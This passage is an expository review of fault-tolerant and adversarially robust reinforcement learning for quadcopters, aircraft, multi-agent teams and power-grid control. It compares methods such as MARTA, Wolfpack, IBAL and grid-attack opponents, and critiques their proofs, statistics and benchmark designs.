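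An explicit diagnosis is useful even if it doesn't improve the robot's movements. An engineer can measure its accuracy separately, and an operator can use it to decide whether to stop the robot for repair. Kyon's 32 numbers can't be used in either way without further analysis. But with an implicit estimate, an unfamiliar fault doesn't have to be matched to a category on a fixed list, and the policy never depends on a single yes-or-no decision.

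### Flight control and its guarantees

Aircraft have less time to recover, and engineers usually want proof that a controller is safe. *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (Wafi, 2026) combines a learned controller for a simulated quadcopter with a fault estimator that has proven error limits. The estimator, a proportional-integral observer, runs its own model of the quadcopter and compares the predicted motion with the measured motion. It uses the difference to correct its estimate of the quadcopter's state, and adds up the difference over time to estimate the fault.

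In a simplified version of the observer, each step removes a fraction K of the error in the fault estimate. If the fault stays constant, the error is multiplied by 1 − K at each step, so with K = 0.2, about 11% remains after ten steps. If the fault instead grows by d per step, the error settles at d/K, which is 5d for the same K. For the full observer, Wafi proves that the error shrinks exponentially when the fault is constant and there are no disturbances, and that it stays within a limit when the fault changes slowly and disturbances are bounded.

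These guarantees cover only the fault estimate and don't ensure that the quadcopter stays in the air. A fault that appears abruptly and then stays constant meets the first condition after the jump, but the quadcopter may tip over before the estimate becomes accurate. The observer also uses a linear model that is accurate only near hovering. The learned controller was trained only on yaw (rotation about the vertical axis), and even an accurate fault estimate doesn't prove that its commands are safe.

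Losing one rotor can quickly take a quadcopter out of that range. The two rotors on one diagonal spin clockwise and the two on the other spin anticlockwise. If one stops, the opposite rotor also has to stop to keep the craft from rolling over. The remaining two spin in the same direction, so their reaction torque turns the whole craft, and a better fault estimate alone can't restore normal hovering. Pham and colleagues mention a non-learning controller that can keep a quadcopter flying after it loses two opposite rotors, with reduced manoeuvrability.

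Partial faults leave more room for adaptation. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) use a transformer, a type of network designed for sequences, to infer from recent history when rotors have weakened. Their controller succeeded in 95% of simulated flights with an average position error of 12.9 cm, compared with 86% and 15.3 cm for existing adaptation methods.

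A controller can also keep learning in flight. Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, combines a policy trained in advance with one that adapts on a simulated Cessna Citation II. The adaptive part repeatedly estimates a local model

Δxₜ₊₁ ≈ FΔxₜ + GΔuₜ

where Δx is the change in the aircraft's motion and Δu the change in its controls. If the elevator loses half its effect, the corresponding column of G should halve. When the model's prediction error passes a threshold, the program discards its confidence in the old estimates so that new data can change them quickly. This doesn't require a list of faults, but the controls have to move before the data can show what they still do.

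The combined controller tracked the desired attitude better than either part alone. It compensated well for weakened ailerons but only partly for a weakened elevator. Resetting the estimates prevents them from diverging when the dynamics change rapidly, but this safeguard does not guarantee that the aircraft stays under control.

A designer can limit the learned part of a controller to obtain a guarantee about the aircraft's motion. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) adds a bounded learned correction to a conventional feedback controller. The proof relates the required strength of the feedback to the size of the learning error and the disturbances, and it identifies a region that the system won't leave even when its actuators reach their limits. The proof assumes the actuators can still deliver the feedback, so if a control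 surface stopped working, the designer would need a new proof for flight without it.

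## Teams in which some agents fail or are disabled

When a team of robots loses a member, each remaining robot acts on its own partial view of the scene and may not know that a teammate has stopped working.

### How agents come to depend on each other

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share one reward, and each has a policy that turns its observations into actions. Most methods train the agents together in a simulator, where the training program can use information about the whole scene. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations.

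Most of the experiments below use QMIX, an algorithm that learns a value Qᵢ for each action of each agent i. A mixing network combines the agents' values into a team value, Q_tot. The network is built so that raising one Qᵢ never lowers Q_tot, so if each agent picks the action with its highest Qᵢ, the team also gets the highest Q_tot. A simpler algorithm, VDN, adds the individual values.

Training of this kind teaches each agent what works well given how its teammates usually behave. Suppose two robots can lift a crate together for a reward of 10, or each fetch a small box for a reward of 3. If the teammate always turns up during training, each robot learns to go to the crate. If the teammate later breaks down, the other robot waits at the crate and earns nothing, because it never had to learn when to give up and fetch a box. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust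 Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) say that trained teams are brittle because the agents rarely met situations in training where coordination partly failed.

### Choosing who fails and when

MARTA, which Mguni and colleagues published at the ICML conference in 2026, adds two learners to an existing algorithm such as QMIX. The Switcher decides when to cause a malfunction and in which agent, and the Adversary supplies the faulty action. A training step works like this:

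1. Each agent's policy proposes an action. For each agent, the Adversary also proposes a faulty action.
2. The Switcher picks a number from 0 to N, where N is the number of agents. Zero means no malfunction.
3. If it picks agent i, that agent carries out the faulty action while the others carry out their own.
4. The team receives the reward r and the Adversary receives −r. The Switcher also receives −r, and it pays a cost c if it caused a malfunction.
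5. A coin flip decides whether the malfunction ends. If it doesn't, the same agent is faulty in the next step too.

The penalty leads the Switcher to trigger malfunctions only when they do the most damage. On a grid of simulated roads, it concentrated them at intersections and at the points where vehicles enter or leave. After training, the designer removes the Switcher and the Adversary, so the deployed team needs hardly any extra computation.

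Faulty agents in MARTA either act at random or favour the actions that are worst for the team, and are never switched off. Mguni and colleagues mention stuck actuators and corrupted control modules as examples of what they want to model. But unlike a robot that moves at random, a stuck robot stays in one place, where its teammates can learn to work around it.

The malfunctions are also short, so MARTA trains mainly for brief takeovers. In the listed settings, a malfunction has a probability of 0.5 to 0.95 of ending after each step, which gives an average length of one to two steps.

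A variant, MARTA-B, uses the failure budget described earlier and includes the number of malfunctions remaining, y, in the state. Suppose a malfunction would reduce the team's return by 4 if it happened now and by 9 if it happened at a junction in the next step. With a cost of 2 per malfunction and no limit on their number, the Switcher causes both. If y is 1, it waits for the junction. The constraint as printed caps the total number of malfunctions over all of training. A cap for each episode would make more sense, because otherwise the team would stop encountering malfunctions once the Switcher had used them up. The experiments vary the cost but not the budget.

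### What the proofs cover

Mguni and colleagues analyse a version of MARTA that keeps a table of values Q(s,a), where a lists the actions of all agents. Leaving out the Switcher's own entry in the table, the rule is

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ min{ MQ(s), r + γ max Q(s′,a′) } − Q(s,a) ]

MQ(s) = c + min over i and aᵢ of max over a₋ᵢ of Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the faulty agent's action and a₋ᵢ the actions of the others. MQ is the team's value if the Switcher picks the most harmful agent and action and the others respond as well as they can. It replaces the post-failure value G in the capped Q-learning rule for the controller–stopper game. Suppose the team's value is 10 without a malfunction, 4 if agent 1 malfunctions and 7 if agent 2 does. A Switcher with a cost of 2 picks agent 1, because 4 + 2 is less than both 7 + 2 and 10. With a cost of 7 it causes no malfunction, because even 4 + 7 is more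 than 10.

The paper proves that this rule converges to a single solution. One step in the proof is false, because it implies that a malfunction makes no difference to the team's value when two lists of values are identical. The step is unnecessary, because the proof separately shows that the value with a malfunction and the value without one each satisfy the contraction property, and taking the smaller of the two preserves it.

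The order of moves in the formula for MQ is harder to repair. The formula lets the healthy agents choose after the faulty agent has acted, but agents in MARTA act at the same moment. Suppose two agents reach a junction with two lanes and earn 1 if they take different lanes and 0 if they collide. The formula gives a value of 1, because a healthy agent that sees which lane the faulty one takes can always take the other. When both act at once, the healthy agent can guarantee only 0.5 on average, by choosing its lane at random. The paper claims that the team and the Switcher can commit in either order with the same result, but the contraction property proves only that the formula has one solution.

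The convergence result also holds when values are approximated by weighted sums of features, with the same error limit as in Mguni's stopping game. At the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, the error is at most about seven times the smallest error those features allow. Mguni and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees don't extend directly to deep networks, which QMIX and VDN use.

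### How much MARTA helped

Mguni and colleagues tested MARTA on four kinds of task. In Traffic Junction, vehicles must cross intersections without colliding. In Level-Based Foraging, some food is too heavy for one agent to collect. In SimpleTag, several pursuers chase an evader, and in StarCraft, each agent controls one unit in a battle. At each step of a test, one agent malfunctioned with a probability p between 0.1 and 0.6. Some tests used the same agent throughout, while others drew a new one at each step. The table gives average returns.

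| Task | QMIX | With MARTA | Gain | VDN | With MARTA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction | −54.2 | −48.2 | 11.1% | −40.1 | −24.9 | 37.8% |
| Foraging | 0.65 | 0.94 | 44.6% | 0.94 | 0.97 | 3.2% |
| SimpleTag | 395 | 480 | 21.4% | 347 | 420 | 21.2% |
| StarCraft, 3 marines | 1.14 | 2.45 | 114.9% | 2.57 | 5.57 | 116.7% |
| StarCraft, 8 marines | 4.18 | 4.57 | 9.3% | 5.08 | 5.58 | 9.8% |
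| StarCraft, 2 stalkers and 3 zealots | 4.87 | 6.08 | 24.8% | 6.05 | 7.31 | 20.8% |

MARTA had the higher average in all twelve comparisons, which is good evidence that it helps against this kind of malfunction. In Traffic Junction, it also reduced collisions, and its return held up as malfunctions became more frequent, while plain QMIX's fell quickly. MARTA learned this task more slowly than plain QMIX at first, but later overtook it.

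The sizes of the gains are less certain, because each average comes from three training runs. With eight marines, QMIX gained 0.39 points, but the standard deviation between runs was about as large (0.36 without MARTA and 0.45 with it). The largest percentage gains start from very low returns. On StarCraft's usual scale, a complete victory is worth 20 points. If Mguni and colleagues used that scale, a QMIX team with a return of 2.45 won at most one battle in eight, even with MARTA.

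Switching the base algorithm from QMIX to VDN sometimes helped as much as adding MARTA to QMIX. In foraging, plain VDN scored 0.94 with malfunctions at 40% of steps, the same score that QMIX with MARTA reached at 20%. Plain VDN also matched or beat QMIX with MARTA on all three StarCraft maps, while facing equal or higher malfunction rates. The StarCraft comparison isn't exact, because the same agent always malfunctioned in the VDN tests, while the faulty agent changed in the QMIX tests.

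The paper's evaluation protocol is to report the best checkpoint, the saved version of the policy with the highest average return. Picking the best of many noisy scores makes every method look better than it is, especially methods whose scores fluctuate more. The returns in the table avoid this because they are averaged over the last five checkpoints of each run.

To test whether the Switcher's choices matter, Mguni and colleagues replaced it with a random trigger that caused malfunctions at a fixed rate and was equally likely to pick any agent. In SimpleTag, the team trained with the learned Switcher did much better. But the random trigger's rate wasn't tied to how often the Switcher acted, so some of the difference may come from the number of malfunctions rather than their timing.

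These malfunctions are usually brief, like the overrides in the probabilistic action-robust MDP. Even at the highest rate, p = 0.6, an agent has only a 0.6% chance of malfunctioning for ten steps in a row, so healthy teammates can often just wait until it works again.

### Teammates that turn hostile

Mguni and colleagues also compared MARTA with two earlier methods for training robust teams. The first, M3DDPG (2019), builds on MADDPG, an algorithm for teams with continuous actions. Each agent i learns to maximise

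min over a₋ᵢ of Qᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

where the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ can only move a limited distance from what they would normally do. All the others therefore work slightly against agent i at every step. Finding the exact minimum is usually intractable, so M3DDPG takes a single step in the direction that lowers Qᵢ fastest. *ROMAX* (2021) points out that this finds only a nearby bad case and can miss a much worse one further away.

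The step can be very small. An adapted version of M3DDPG in *SAJA* (2025) scales it by 0.001. If a teammate normally pushes with a force of 1, this step prepares the agent for a force of about 0.999, but a failed teammate exerts no force. The method can still be too cautious, because it treats every teammate as hostile all the time. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies* (2019) found it too pessimistic for fully cooperative tasks.

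In SimpleTag, MADDPG with MARTA consistently did better than plain MADDPG and M3DDPG. The test replaced one agent's whole action at a time, which favoured MARTA because its training does the same, unlike M3DDPG's.

The second method, EIR (2023), is designed for teammates that deliberately work against the team. It treats the problem as a Bayesian game, in which each agent has a hidden type, cooperative or hostile. The others have to act without knowing it, but can infer it from behaviour. Suppose a cooperative teammate moves towards the food 90% of the time and a hostile one 10% of the time, and 5% of teammates are hostile. The probability that a teammate is hostile rises to 32% after one move in the wrong direction and 81% after two. Unlike a broken part, a clever opponent can delay detection by cooperating until a betrayal does the most harm.

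MARTA and EIR performed about equally well when the same agent malfunctioned in training and testing. When any agent could malfunction at any step during the test, MARTA did better on all four tasks. This may be because beliefs about agents' types help only when the same agent stays faulty, since its past mistakes then show which teammate to distrust. Past mistakes don't help predict the next fault if it moves at random. Because a broken robot stays broken, the test with a fixed faulty agent is closer to component failure, and MARTA had no clear advantage in that test.

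### Attacking the agents that help

The Switcher in MARTA picks one agent at a time. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a group of agents in sequence. The attack first forces a random agent to take the action with the lowest Q_tot for one step. It then identifies the teammates whose behaviour would change most in response and forces them to take their worst actions for the next three steps. In a StarCraft battle, these teammates are often the units that come to heal or protect the first target.

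As in MARTA, the attacked agents keep acting, but always against the team. The attacker decides when to attack using a network that predicts the next states and estimates how much value the team would lose. On a map with ten units per side, two four-step attacks reduced the win rate of a plain QMIX team from 99.2% to 10.4%.

WALL, a method that trains against these attacks, recovered most of the loss. The following win rates are averages over six maps, with five training runs each.

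| Training | No attack | Random attack | Wolfpack attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QMIX | 98.7% | 78.6% | 39.4% |
| Random attacks | 99.3% | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Wolfpack attacks (WALL) | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.4% |

WALL beat training on random attacks even when the test attack was random, and it didn't reduce nominal performance. When Lee, Hwang and colleagues replaced the chosen attack steps with random ones but kept the number of attacks the same, the trained teams became less robust, which is cleaner evidence than MARTA's that the timing of attacks matters.

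Teams became more robust when the first target was chosen at random than when it was the agent whose worst action did the most harm. Concentrating the attacks on too few moments also made teams less robust. In both cases, the team probably trained on too narrow a range of attacks.

### Tests with units switched off

IBAL, a method by Lee, Kang and colleagues, attacks the links between agents instead of the team's value. At the start of each training episode, it randomly splits the team into two groups. It hides each group from the other and replaces some of the smaller group's actions with ones as unrelated as possible to what the larger group is doing.

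Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), measures this connection. H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. If two marines always fire at the same target, knowing one's action removes all uncertainty about the other's, and the mutual information is high. If they act independently, it is zero. In practice, the replacement actions made units retreat from the fight.

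Lee, Kang and colleagues then disabled one or two randomly chosen units, which the other studies in this section didn't test. With one unit disabled, IBAL teams won 88.4% of battles on the map with eight marines and 88.7% on the map with ten units. Most other methods, including WALL, lost far more of their performance. Lee, Kang and colleagues describe the disabled units as entirely absent, so the tests seem to cover teams that start a unit short, which is easier than losing one mid-battle.

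IBAL never disables a unit in training, but its attacks can have a similar effect, because a marine that keeps walking away from the fight and can't see its teammates contributes about as much as a disabled one. The attack can also last a whole episode. On the three smaller maps below, the attacked group has at most one unit, and the program replaces that unit's action at every step.

| Map | Attack | Plain QMIX | WALL | IBAL |
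|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | Wolfpack | 38.8% | 83.3% | 70.1% |
| 3 marines | Interaction-breaking | 0% | 0% | 78.3% |
| 3 stalkers | Wolfpack | 66.7% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 stalkers | Interaction-breaking | 6.2% | 26.2% | 91.7% |
| 2 stalkers, 3 zealots | Wolfpack | 39.2% | 92.7% | 83.4% |
| 2 stalkers, 3 zealots | Interaction-breaking | 3.1% | 13.5% | 78.7% |

WALL teams, which trained on four-step attacks, were almost helpless when the attack didn't stop. IBAL teams coped well with both brief and unending attacks, although WALL teams did better against the four-step attack on two of the three maps. WALL's weakness against unending attacks may be partly due to the blanked-out observations, which it never trained on. Still, the results suggest that training on brief malfunctions prepares a team poorly for losing a teammate permanently, and MARTA's malfunctions are even shorter.

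### Whether robustness carries over

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) examined this question on a much larger scale in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained teams for 18 tasks involving robot hands, groups of quadcopters, traffic lights and voltage control, and tested each team under 13 disturbances to its observations, actions or environment. With five training runs and 34 versions of the settings, they ran 82,620 experiments in total.

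The study measured robustness, which is the return while a disturbance continues, and resilience, which is the return when the team starts from the bad state a disturbance caused but everything is working again. A permanent failure combines the two difficulties, because the team has to recover from a bad state while one member is still missing. Neither measure captures that combination, and none of the 13 disturbances switched an agent off. The action disturbances replaced an agent's policy 10% of the time if they affected all agents and 20% of the time if they affected one.

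Under mild disturbances, the teams that cooperated best in normal conditions were usually the most robust. This link weakened as the disturbances grew, so performance in normal conditions is a poor predictor of how a team will handle a severe failure. Teams that withstood disturbed actions didn't reliably withstand disturbed observations. Li and colleagues cite EIR, whose policies are robust to hostile actions but vulnerable to false observations.

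They also conclude that robustness to small disturbances in all agents doesn't carry over to a large disturbance in one. This would explain why M3DDPG fails when a single teammate goes badly wrong. The statistical evidence for the conclusion is weak. The reported test appears to use all 144 cells of a 12-by-12 table of correlations, which would count every pair of disturbances twice and include each one's perfect correlation with itself. Without the duplicates, the result would probably not be significant. The corresponding result for observations, actions and environment is stronger and would probably remain significant after the correction.

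In the StarCraft tests, robustness to one kind of attack sometimes carried over to another. WALL teams, which trained only on altered actions, won 86.7% of battles under an attack on their observations on the map with two stalkers and three zealots, compared with 58.3% for plain QMIX. On the map with three marines, they did slightly worse than plain QMIX, winning 70.0% compared with 76.3%. A designer can't tell in advance whether robustness will carry over, so the only safe way to test whether a team can handle a missing teammate is to remove one.

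### How much depends on the settings

In 9 of the 18 tasks, hyperparameters (settings the designer fixes before training, such as the learning rate) mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Li and colleagues picked the best settings for each task and raised robustness by 35% and resilience by 60% on average, without any adversary. Most of MARTA's gains are no larger than these, although the tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison.

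Letting the critic learn faster than the policy was an unusual setting, but it helped. Sharing one network between all agents, a common way to save data, often reduced robustness, perhaps because every agent then had the same weaknesses. Sharing did help when the agents were interchangeable.

The 35% figure is probably optimistic because Li and colleagues chose the settings using the same scores they report, and their early-stopping rule saves the checkpoint with the best combined score for cooperation, robustness and resilience. This creates the same bias as reporting MARTA's best checkpoint.

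Tuning and adversarial training can also work together. When Li and colleagues applied their settings to ERNIE, an existing method for training robust teams, its robustness rose by 66%. Mguni and colleagues used the same settings with and without MARTA, so their comparison is fair for those settings, but it doesn't measure how much MARTA would add to a QMIX team already tuned for malfunctions.

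## Power grids under attack on their lines

A power line is either in service or out of service, so an attacker who cuts one disables it completely. Grid controllers are normally told which lines are connected, so they don't have to diagnose the failure. But the power that the line carried moves onto other lines immediately, and the controller has to deal with the consequences.

Suppose three identical lines connect a power station to a city. Each can carry 100 MW, and together they carry 240 MW, or 80 MW each. If one line is cut, the other two carry 120 MW each. If one of these overheats and its protection system disconnects it, the last line has to carry all 240 MW and soon goes out as well, leaving the city without power.

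Engineers estimate the flow on line ℓ after the loss of line e as

f_ℓ + L_ℓe f_e

where f_ℓ and f_e are the flows before the loss and L_ℓe is the share of e's flow that moves to ℓ. In the example this share is one half. The formula fails for a bridge, a line that is the only link between two parts of the grid, because its power has nowhere else to go.

Operators guard against cascades with the N−1 criterion, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any single element, such as a line or a power plant. To meet it, they can send at most 200 MW in total over the three lines, although the lines' limits add up to 300 MW.

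In *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020) point out that simulating every possible loss takes too long when operators update their plans every 15 minutes instead of every three hours. They want a controller that learns in advance to keep the grid ready to survive an unexpected loss at any moment, and that then keeps the grid running for hours. They call this the continuous N−1 problem.

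### What the controller can do

A controller can switch lines on and off or rearrange the connections inside a substation. Each substation has two busbars, and moving some lines from one to the other splits the substation into two separate nodes, which changes the paths power can take. Both kinds of change cost almost nothing. The controller can also redispatch generation by telling some power plants to produce more and others less, but producers charge for this.

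*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) counts 178 useful substation changes on a test grid with 14 substations and 66,810 on one with 36. The French grid operator RTE launched a series of competitions in 2019, Learning to Run a Power Network, to find out whether reinforcement learning could choose among so many options. The competition simulator works in five-minute steps and disconnects lines that stay overloaded for too long. An episode ends early if any consumer or generator loses its connection.

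### An opponent that attacks once a day

Omnes and colleagues designed the opponent for the 2020 robustness competition, which used the grid with 36 substations and 59 lines. The opponent receives the same observations as the controller and can either do nothing or cut one of ten lines, all of which also go out of service for planned maintenance. Each attack lasts four hours, and there is at most one in each 24-hour period.

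The opponent attacks at a random time within the period and chooses the line with probability proportional to its current load divided by its average load. A line at 60% of its limit that usually runs at 40% gets a weight of 1.5, while a line that always runs at 90% gets a weight of 1. This favours harmful cuts but spreads them over all ten lines.

The ideal opponent would minimise the controller's return, as in the worst-case games described earlier. Omnes and colleagues used a fixed rule instead, because a trained opponent would have needed strong and varied controllers to practise against. Training against a fixed rule is a random-failure problem. The controller can shift power to influence which line goes out, but it can't prevent the daily attack.

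Contestants could train their controllers in the simulator with this opponent switched on. Omnes and colleagues then tested three of the contestants' entries, one entry from an earlier competition without attacks, and two simple baselines, running each with and without attacks. On the competition's scale, an immediate blackout scores −100, doing nothing scores 0, and completing the scenario scores 80, with up to 20 more points for low operating costs.

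| Controller | Competition it entered | Score without attacks | Score with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agnet | With attacks | 71.2 | 61.1 |
| binbinchen | With attacks | 64.0 | 52.4 |
| lujixiang | With attacks | 73.7 | 45.0 |
| zenghsh3 | Without attacks | 58.2 | 19.1 |
| Only reconnects lines | Baseline | 25.8 | 10.8 |

The entry from the competition without attacks lost two thirds of its score under attack, while the others lost between 14% and 39%. This fits the idea that practice with attacks helps, but Omnes and colleagues acknowledge that one strong controller without such practice is not enough for a firm conclusion. Contestants in the later competition could also redispatch generation, which the earlier rules didn't allow, so their controllers may have been better for reasons other than practice with attacks.

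### Prepared for a cut, or good at repairing the damage

A controller can survive the loss of a line by preparing for it or by reacting well afterwards. To measure preparation alone, Omnes and colleagues turned the opponent off and simulated the loss of each of the ten lines at every step. The controller earned a point for each line whose loss caused no overload before it could respond. They weighted the points so that the worst fifth of the lines accounted for 95% of the total. With ten lines, a single line whose loss causes an overload lowers the score by about 78%.

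The controller rl_agnet did best in almost every scenario. The other two entries from the competition with attacks did no better than the baseline that only reconnects lines, even though they had scored far higher under attack. They probably let the grid enter states that violate N−1 and rely on fixing overloads as they arise. That works if the controller has time to act. In the simulator it usually has a few five-minute steps, but a badly overloaded line can disconnect immediately.

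### Random, load-based and learned attacks

In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained an opponent with PPO to reduce a fixed controller's reward. The opponent could cut about a sixth of the lines on the same 36-substation grid, at most once every 50 steps. That allows nearly six attacks a day, so the test is much harsher than the competition's.

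The controller that won the 2020 robustness competition completed all 864 steps, or three days, when no lines were attacked. It survived 155 steps against cuts that favoured heavily loaded lines and 104 against random cuts, but the learned opponent caused a blackout after 7 steps on average. A line's load is therefore a poor predictor of how much damage its loss will do, and training gave the opponent a better way to choose lines.

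Attacks learned against one controller also worked on others. An opponent trained against the winner of an earlier 2020 competition reduced the survival of the third-placed entry from 451 steps to 98, although the two controllers used different algorithms. Pan and colleagues conclude that some lines are critical whichever controller runs the grid, so keeping a controller's code secret is not enough to protect it.

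They retrained the earlier winner against each kind of opponent and tested every version against all the opponents. The table gives the average number of steps survived out of 864.

| Opponent in training | No attack | Random | Load-based | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Load-based | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

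Training against the learned opponent helped against all three opponents and eliminated blackouts when there was no attack. Training against the two simpler opponents gave modest protection against both of them and none against the learned one. This is the most direct evidence on whether protection against one kind of attack carries over to another, and it suggests that protection carries over from strong attacks to weak ones but not from weak to strong.

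The evidence comes from one controller design, with three training runs per row. The learned opponent in the last column seems to be the one used in training. It stayed fixed while the controller improved, so an attacker retrained against the new controller might find other weak lines. Even without such an attacker, the best version lasted only 28 hours on average.

In *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Peter and Korkali (2024) tested a rule-based opponent that attacks at every step and cuts all heavily loaded lines at once. Their controller uses one policy while every line is below a load threshold and another when any line exceeds it. They raised the load on a 14-substation grid by 25% and started each run with one to five lines already cut. With one line cut at the start, average survival was 95.1 with the controller and 70.2 without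 it. With five lines cut, average survival was 99.1 with the controller and 0.9 without it.

These figures are hard to accept, partly because the controller did better after five cuts than after one. One of this grid's 20 lines is a bridge, so a quarter of all five-line combinations include it. Under the competitions' rules, an episode ends when a bridge goes out. If the figures are percentages of a full run, no controller could average much more than 75 after five cuts under those rules, so the study must have used other rules or measured something else.

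The opponent's rule can't be right as printed either, because it would cut every line in the grid whenever no line is heavily loaded. Peter and Korkali also compare their controller only with having no controller, so their study doesn't show what training against attacks contributed.

### Controllers that failed under attack

Van der Sar and colleagues ran their own experiments on the 14-substation grid, in episodes of about four weeks. They trained each PPO controller five times, with or without an opponent that cuts lines. They compared these controllers with a greedy one, which simulates every available action one step ahead and picks the action that minimizes the load on the most heavily loaded line. The table gives the share of each episode that the controllers survived.

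| Controller | Tested without attacks | Tested with attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 20.9% | 1.9% |
| Greedy | 100% | 9.0% |
| PPO, trained without attacks | 87.3% | 4.7% |
| PPO, trained with attacks | 57.9% | 5.7% |

Under attack, no controller completed an episode, and even the greedy one lasted only about two and a half days. It took 365 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2 for PPO, but both are fast enough for five-minute steps. Van der Sar and colleagues then combined the best design choices from their other experiments, including a set of only nine actions. This raised PPO's survival under attack to 8.6%, still below the greedy controller's.

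Training with attacks raised performance by one percentage point under attack but lowered it by 29 points without attacks. Pan and colleagues instead found that training against attacks improved performance without attacks, probably because their controller had already learned to run the grid before the attacks began. They report that training from random initial weights was difficult. In the experiments of van der Sar and colleagues, the learning curve under attack was almost flat, so the drop in performance without attacks may come from failed training rather than from caution. The two PPO versions also used different training settings, which could explain part of the gap.

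### Cuts that no controller could survive

A low score under attack may be due more to the opponent than to the controller. Van der Sar and colleagues cite an earlier study that excluded certain lines of the 14-substation grid from attack because cutting them left the grid almost inoperable. They confirm that controllers struggle in the current adversarial setting and recommend repeating their experiments with a more balanced opponent.

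A few lines whose loss always ends the episode can account for most failures in a long test. Suppose an opponent cuts one of 20 lines at random every day, and one of them is a bridge, a line whose loss splits the grid in two. If the split ends the episode, each attack has a 5% chance of ending it whatever the controller does. The chance of surviving 28 attacks is then 0.95²⁸, or about 24%, even for a perfect controller. A controller that completed 20% of episodes would therefore be close to the best possible result.

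We have no such upper limit for the survival figures of van der Sar and colleagues. The greedy controller's results show that surviving 9% of an episode was possible, but the true limit could be 10% or 90%. One result weakly suggests that it was low. Cutting the greedy controller's options from 178 actions to 9 hardly changed its survival under attack (9.6% and 9.9%), as we would expect if most attacks were either easy to counter or impossible to counter.

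Test designers can exclude the fatal lines. Pan and colleagues excluded lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout, and Omnes and colleagues allowed attacks only on lines that operators already take out for maintenance. Scores then reflect the controller's skill more closely, but they are weaker evidence of security, since a real attacker would look for the excluded lines. If a line is the only connection between two parts of the grid, the remedy is to build a second line.

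Some line cuts are survivable only if the controller prepared for them hours earlier, and these are harder to judge. An evaluator could give a slow search program the full attack schedule in advance and record how long it keeps the grid running. Any attack the grid survives under this program was survivable in principle, though a failure wouldn't prove that the attack was fatal. None of these studies reports such a reference score.

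### Larger grids and a loophole

Recent competitions use a grid with 118 substations and 186 lines. According to *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026), the opponent there can cut up to three lines at once, one in each of three areas, and the controller can respond in all three areas in the same step.

Learned controllers have not clearly outperformed other methods on this grid. Van der Sar and colleagues report that the 2022 winner combined a learned policy with a tree search, while the second- and third-placed controllers used no learning. The second-placed team had tried reinforcement learning but got no better results. The 2023 winner used PPO to change the grid's connections and conventional optimisation to redispatch generation. In 2025, a neural network trained to imitate simulation-based ratings of every action outperformed the leading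 reinforcement-learning controllers on the 2022 grid.

*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller built for the 2026 competition that has no learned decision rule. The controller generates candidate actions with standard grid formulas and optimisation, simulates each one ten minutes ahead, and carries out the best. It completed 189 of 208 week-long scenarios in the final test, scoring 64.4, and 99% of its decisions took less than 0.77 seconds.

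Krame Kadurha and colleagues also tried learned components in earlier versions. A network that proposed extra actions did not detectably improve the score, and the best learned ranking of actions only matched the hand-designed one. A policy that chose actions directly got worse with training. They limit these findings to the models and data they tested.

The controller's high completion rate comes partly from exploiting a rule of the benchmark, so it does not directly measure resistance to attack. The opponent has a list of 22 lines, divided among the three regions, and calls off an attack if any listed line in the target region is already out of service. The controller therefore keeps one listed line per region disconnected whenever the load allows. Over 764 local test runs, this reduced the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62.

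Without the trick, the controller still completed 679 of those runs, down from 706. It faced about three attacks per run in that version, so this result is better evidence of robustness than the official score. The same rule distorts the baselines. A controller that only reconnects lines completed 92 runs, fewer than the 152 completed by doing nothing, because each reconnected line exposed its region to attack again.

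Disconnecting lines in advance gives up some of the grid's redundancy, so it could backfire against an attacker who can choose another target. Krame Kadurha and colleagues propose replacing attackers that follow fixed rules with ones that adapt their timing and targets to cause the most damage. They also suggest training controllers against several such attackers, but they haven't yet tested either idea.
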